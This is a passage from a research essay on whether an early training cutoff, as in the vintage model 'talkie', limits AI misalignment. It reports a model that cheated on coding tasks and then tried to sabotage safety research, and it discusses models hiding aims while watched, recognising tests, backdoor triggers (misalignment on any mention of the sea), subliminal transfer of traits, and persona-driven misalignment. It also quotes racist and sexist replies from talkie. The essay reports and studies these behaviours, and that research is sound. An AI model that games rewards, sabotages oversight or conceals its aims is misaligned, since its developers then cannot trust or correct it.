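A likely explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write the training examples, and then plays that character elsewhere. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona" before misbehaving. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on representations of character that the model already has. In one of its measurements, persona differences scored only 2% higher than writing style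 differences, though another measurement separated the two more clearly.

If the explanation is right, whether a cutoff helps depends largely on whether the bad character has to be an AI. In October 2026, researchers reported producing emergent misalignment in talkie, whose training text contains almost nothing about AI, but only with fine-tuning that suited the period. This makes sense if the model has to recognize the conduct as bad. Talkie was trained on no computer code, so it would be unable to infer anything about a programmer's character from a security flaw. It could recognize watering down milk as dishonest, because its training text includes plenty about merchants who did this.

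The same reasoning suggests that what counts as bad depends on the training text. Advice to quiet a baby with opium syrup would be malicious by the standards of modern text, but many respectable Victorian households used such syrups. Fine-tuning a vintage model on that advice might therefore have little effect on its general behavior. This prediction is untested, and testing it would be a good check on the explanation.

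The talkie result is evidence that a model can generalize from narrow bad conduct to broad bad conduct without a large stock of stories about evil AIs. Such stories may still have played some part, because some later text leaked into talkie's training, *R.U.R.* was in print before the cutoff, and the conversational version learned partly from exchanges with Claude. The base model would give a cleaner test because it didn't learn from those exchanges. Even if it showed the same effect, stories about AI could still make the effect stronger or more frequent in modern models.

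Comparing talkie with its modern twin after the same harmful fine-tuning would give only a rough idea of how much text about AI contributes, because the twin was also trained on text about the rest of the modern world. The filtered and unfiltered models that Tice and colleagues released would allow a more precise comparison, since the main difference between them is text about AI. Tice and colleagues also tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding examples of good AI conduct, but this failed, as one would expect if the bad character can just as well be human.

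### Deceivers and tyrants from before 1931

Old text describes many people who behave badly. Shakespeare's Iago wins Othello's trust while plotting to ruin him, and a deceptive AI might treat its developers the same way. Machiavelli advises rulers on when to break their word, and newspapers of the 1920s reported at length on Charles Ponzi's swindle and Mussolini's rise to power.

A modern experiment suggests that a model can easily take on such a character. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned a model on individually harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, even though the bad example was a person rather than an AI. The same might happen to a model with a 1930 cutoff if it were fine-tuned on facts about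 Napoleon or Robespierre.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked talkie "Who are you?" while turning individual neurons, the model's small computing units, up or down. The replies included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and "Rebellion personified". Breen's project sampled only some of the model's nearly 550,000 neurons and highlighted the strangest and most readable answers, so the results don't show how common any character is or whether "Rebellion" would behave badly. But they suggest that a model without a settled idea of itself as an AI can take on many other roles.

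Bad human characters may be less dangerous than bad AIs in one respect, which is that their deception may be easier to spot. Readers might not be able to detect the deception of a superhuman AI, but a model imitating a swindler from 1925 predicts what that swindler would write, and people have long experience with swindlers. A cutoff might therefore limit how much harm the imitated character can do without making the model any more honest. This is an inference from the safety argument, and no experiment has tested it.

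Ordinary testing might not reveal such a character. Qureshi's account of Evans's work describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model usually behaved normally, but it became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even when the prompt wasn't about food. A 1930 model was trained on many cookbooks, so it could presumably learn a similar trigger.

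### Traits passed on without any visible sign

The October 2026 work also reproduced subliminal learning in talkie. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a model picking up traits from another model's output when the output has no apparent connection to those traits. The paper's example is the one described earlier, in which a fondness for owls passed through lists of numbers. It also reports that misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way.

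A short calculation suggests why knowledge of AI should make no difference. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with identical parameters, and fine-tuning shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters shift by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this shift points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

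Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η|*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves a little towards it. This happens whether the input is a poem or a list of numbers. Real fine-tuning takes many larger steps, so the calculation is only a guide. But it doesn't depend on what the models have read, so a vintage model that learns from a corrupted copy of itself should be as vulnerable as a modern one.

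### Prejudice that the old text treats as respectable

A model can cause harm even when the character it imitates isn't a villain. Polay and colleagues asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered no and wrote that Black professors "should be confined to black pupils". Another reply called women intellectually inferior to men. Two replies can't establish how often talkie writes such things, and the question about the professor invites a prejudiced answer. But Kocur found similar prejudice in the Polish models, and such prejudice is common in print from before 1931.

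Polay and colleagues blame the choice of sources, most of which were probably written by wealthy white men. About five months before the release, Farr had asked Levine and Radford what they would include, what they would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. According to Polay and colleagues, the two considered these questions outside the scope of their work at the time.

For some purposes, prejudiced output is accurate. If a historian asks for an editorial that a segregationist newspaper might have printed in 1930, a good predictor should write a racist one. But the chat interface presents talkie as a voice from 1930, so a casual user could easily mistake one group's opinion for what everyone thought at the time. Many people in 1930 rejected racist views. W. E. B. Du Bois, for example, was then editing *The Crisis*, a monthly magazine that argued against them.

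After the release, the talkie team added a modern model that checks the conversation and hides flagged replies behind a button marked "Show it anyway". The downloadable version has no such check. Polay and colleagues would prefer a warning that the answer is probably incomplete and gives a narrow view of the past. That would be more informative than a label calling the answer inappropriate. They also report that the team described stronger safeguards as putting a thumb on the scale, and they reply that the team had already done that by choosing the training text. They are right about the training text, but using a modern judge to train out the prejudice would introduce the modern influence discussed earlier.

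Builders could instead give more weight to dissenting writers of the period, such as suffragists, anti-colonial journalists and the Black press. In the experiments on AI text, 500 million well-chosen tokens (roughly a few thousand books) late in training changed a model's answers a great deal, which suggests this might work. But Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to match the test situations, and a collection of old magazines would be much less focused. It would also leave out people who never got into print.

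Prejudice may also be harder to detect than the misconduct in the emergent-misalignment experiments. In the old text, prejudiced opinions often come from doctors, judges and clergymen who are otherwise kind and truthful, so a search for a villainous persona in the model could miss the prejudice.

### Which dangers a cutoff affects

These dangers have different causes, and the evidence on them varies a great deal.

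| Danger | Effect of an early cutoff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts a deceptive AI's writing | makes it less likely, for requests that suit the period | argument only |
| An assistant behaves like the AIs it has read about | removes nearly all the examples | filtering reduced bad choices in one set of small models |
| The model behaves like a bad person it has read about | leaves the examples in place | emergent misalignment in talkie, the Hitler experiment in a modern model |
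| The model repeats the prejudices of its sources | makes it worse | replies from talkie and the Polish models |
| Training itself instils bad aims or habits | no direct effect | cheating experiments in modern models |
| The model recognizes that it is being tested | may make it slower to do so | no direct test in vintage models |

Training can teach a model bad habits because it strengthens whatever earns a reward. If a model gets full marks by cheating, training makes cheating more likely, even if the model has never read about an AI that cheats. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and became more broadly misaligned. When researchers used it to help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

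This example doesn't fully separate bad habits from imitation. The model had presumably read about AIs that cheat, and learning to cheat may have made it more likely to act like them. A vintage model could help to distinguish the two. Researchers could reward it for solving arithmetic problems, leave the answers where it could copy them, and see whether it became dishonest about other things. If it did, it probably wouldn't be imitating AIs, though it might still be imitating people who cheat.

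The more serious possibility is that training gives a model a lasting aim of its own, which it hides by behaving well while its developers are watching. A cutoff doesn't change the training process that might produce such an aim. Pretraining alone seems unlikely to produce one, going by Hubinger's estimate. The risk is probably higher when someone further trains a vintage model with reinforcement learning, as Hla did with the physics versions of GPT-1900.

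Ignorance of AI could make it harder for a model to hide such an aim, which is also the argument for filtering alignment research out of training data. Tice and colleagues still see a role for such filtering, for example to remove detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. The training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff contains no such accounts, but it does cover bank examiners, school inspectors and police traps, so the model would be familiar with the general idea of a disguised test.

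A vintage model could also recognize a test from its language. Someone writing a test today may use a phrase or assumption that did not exist in 1930, and the model would assign it a low probability. Researchers could check for this by comparing how well the model predicts their test prompts with how well it predicts genuine letters and memoranda from 1930. If it predicted the test prompts consistently worse, it would have the information to tell the two apart.
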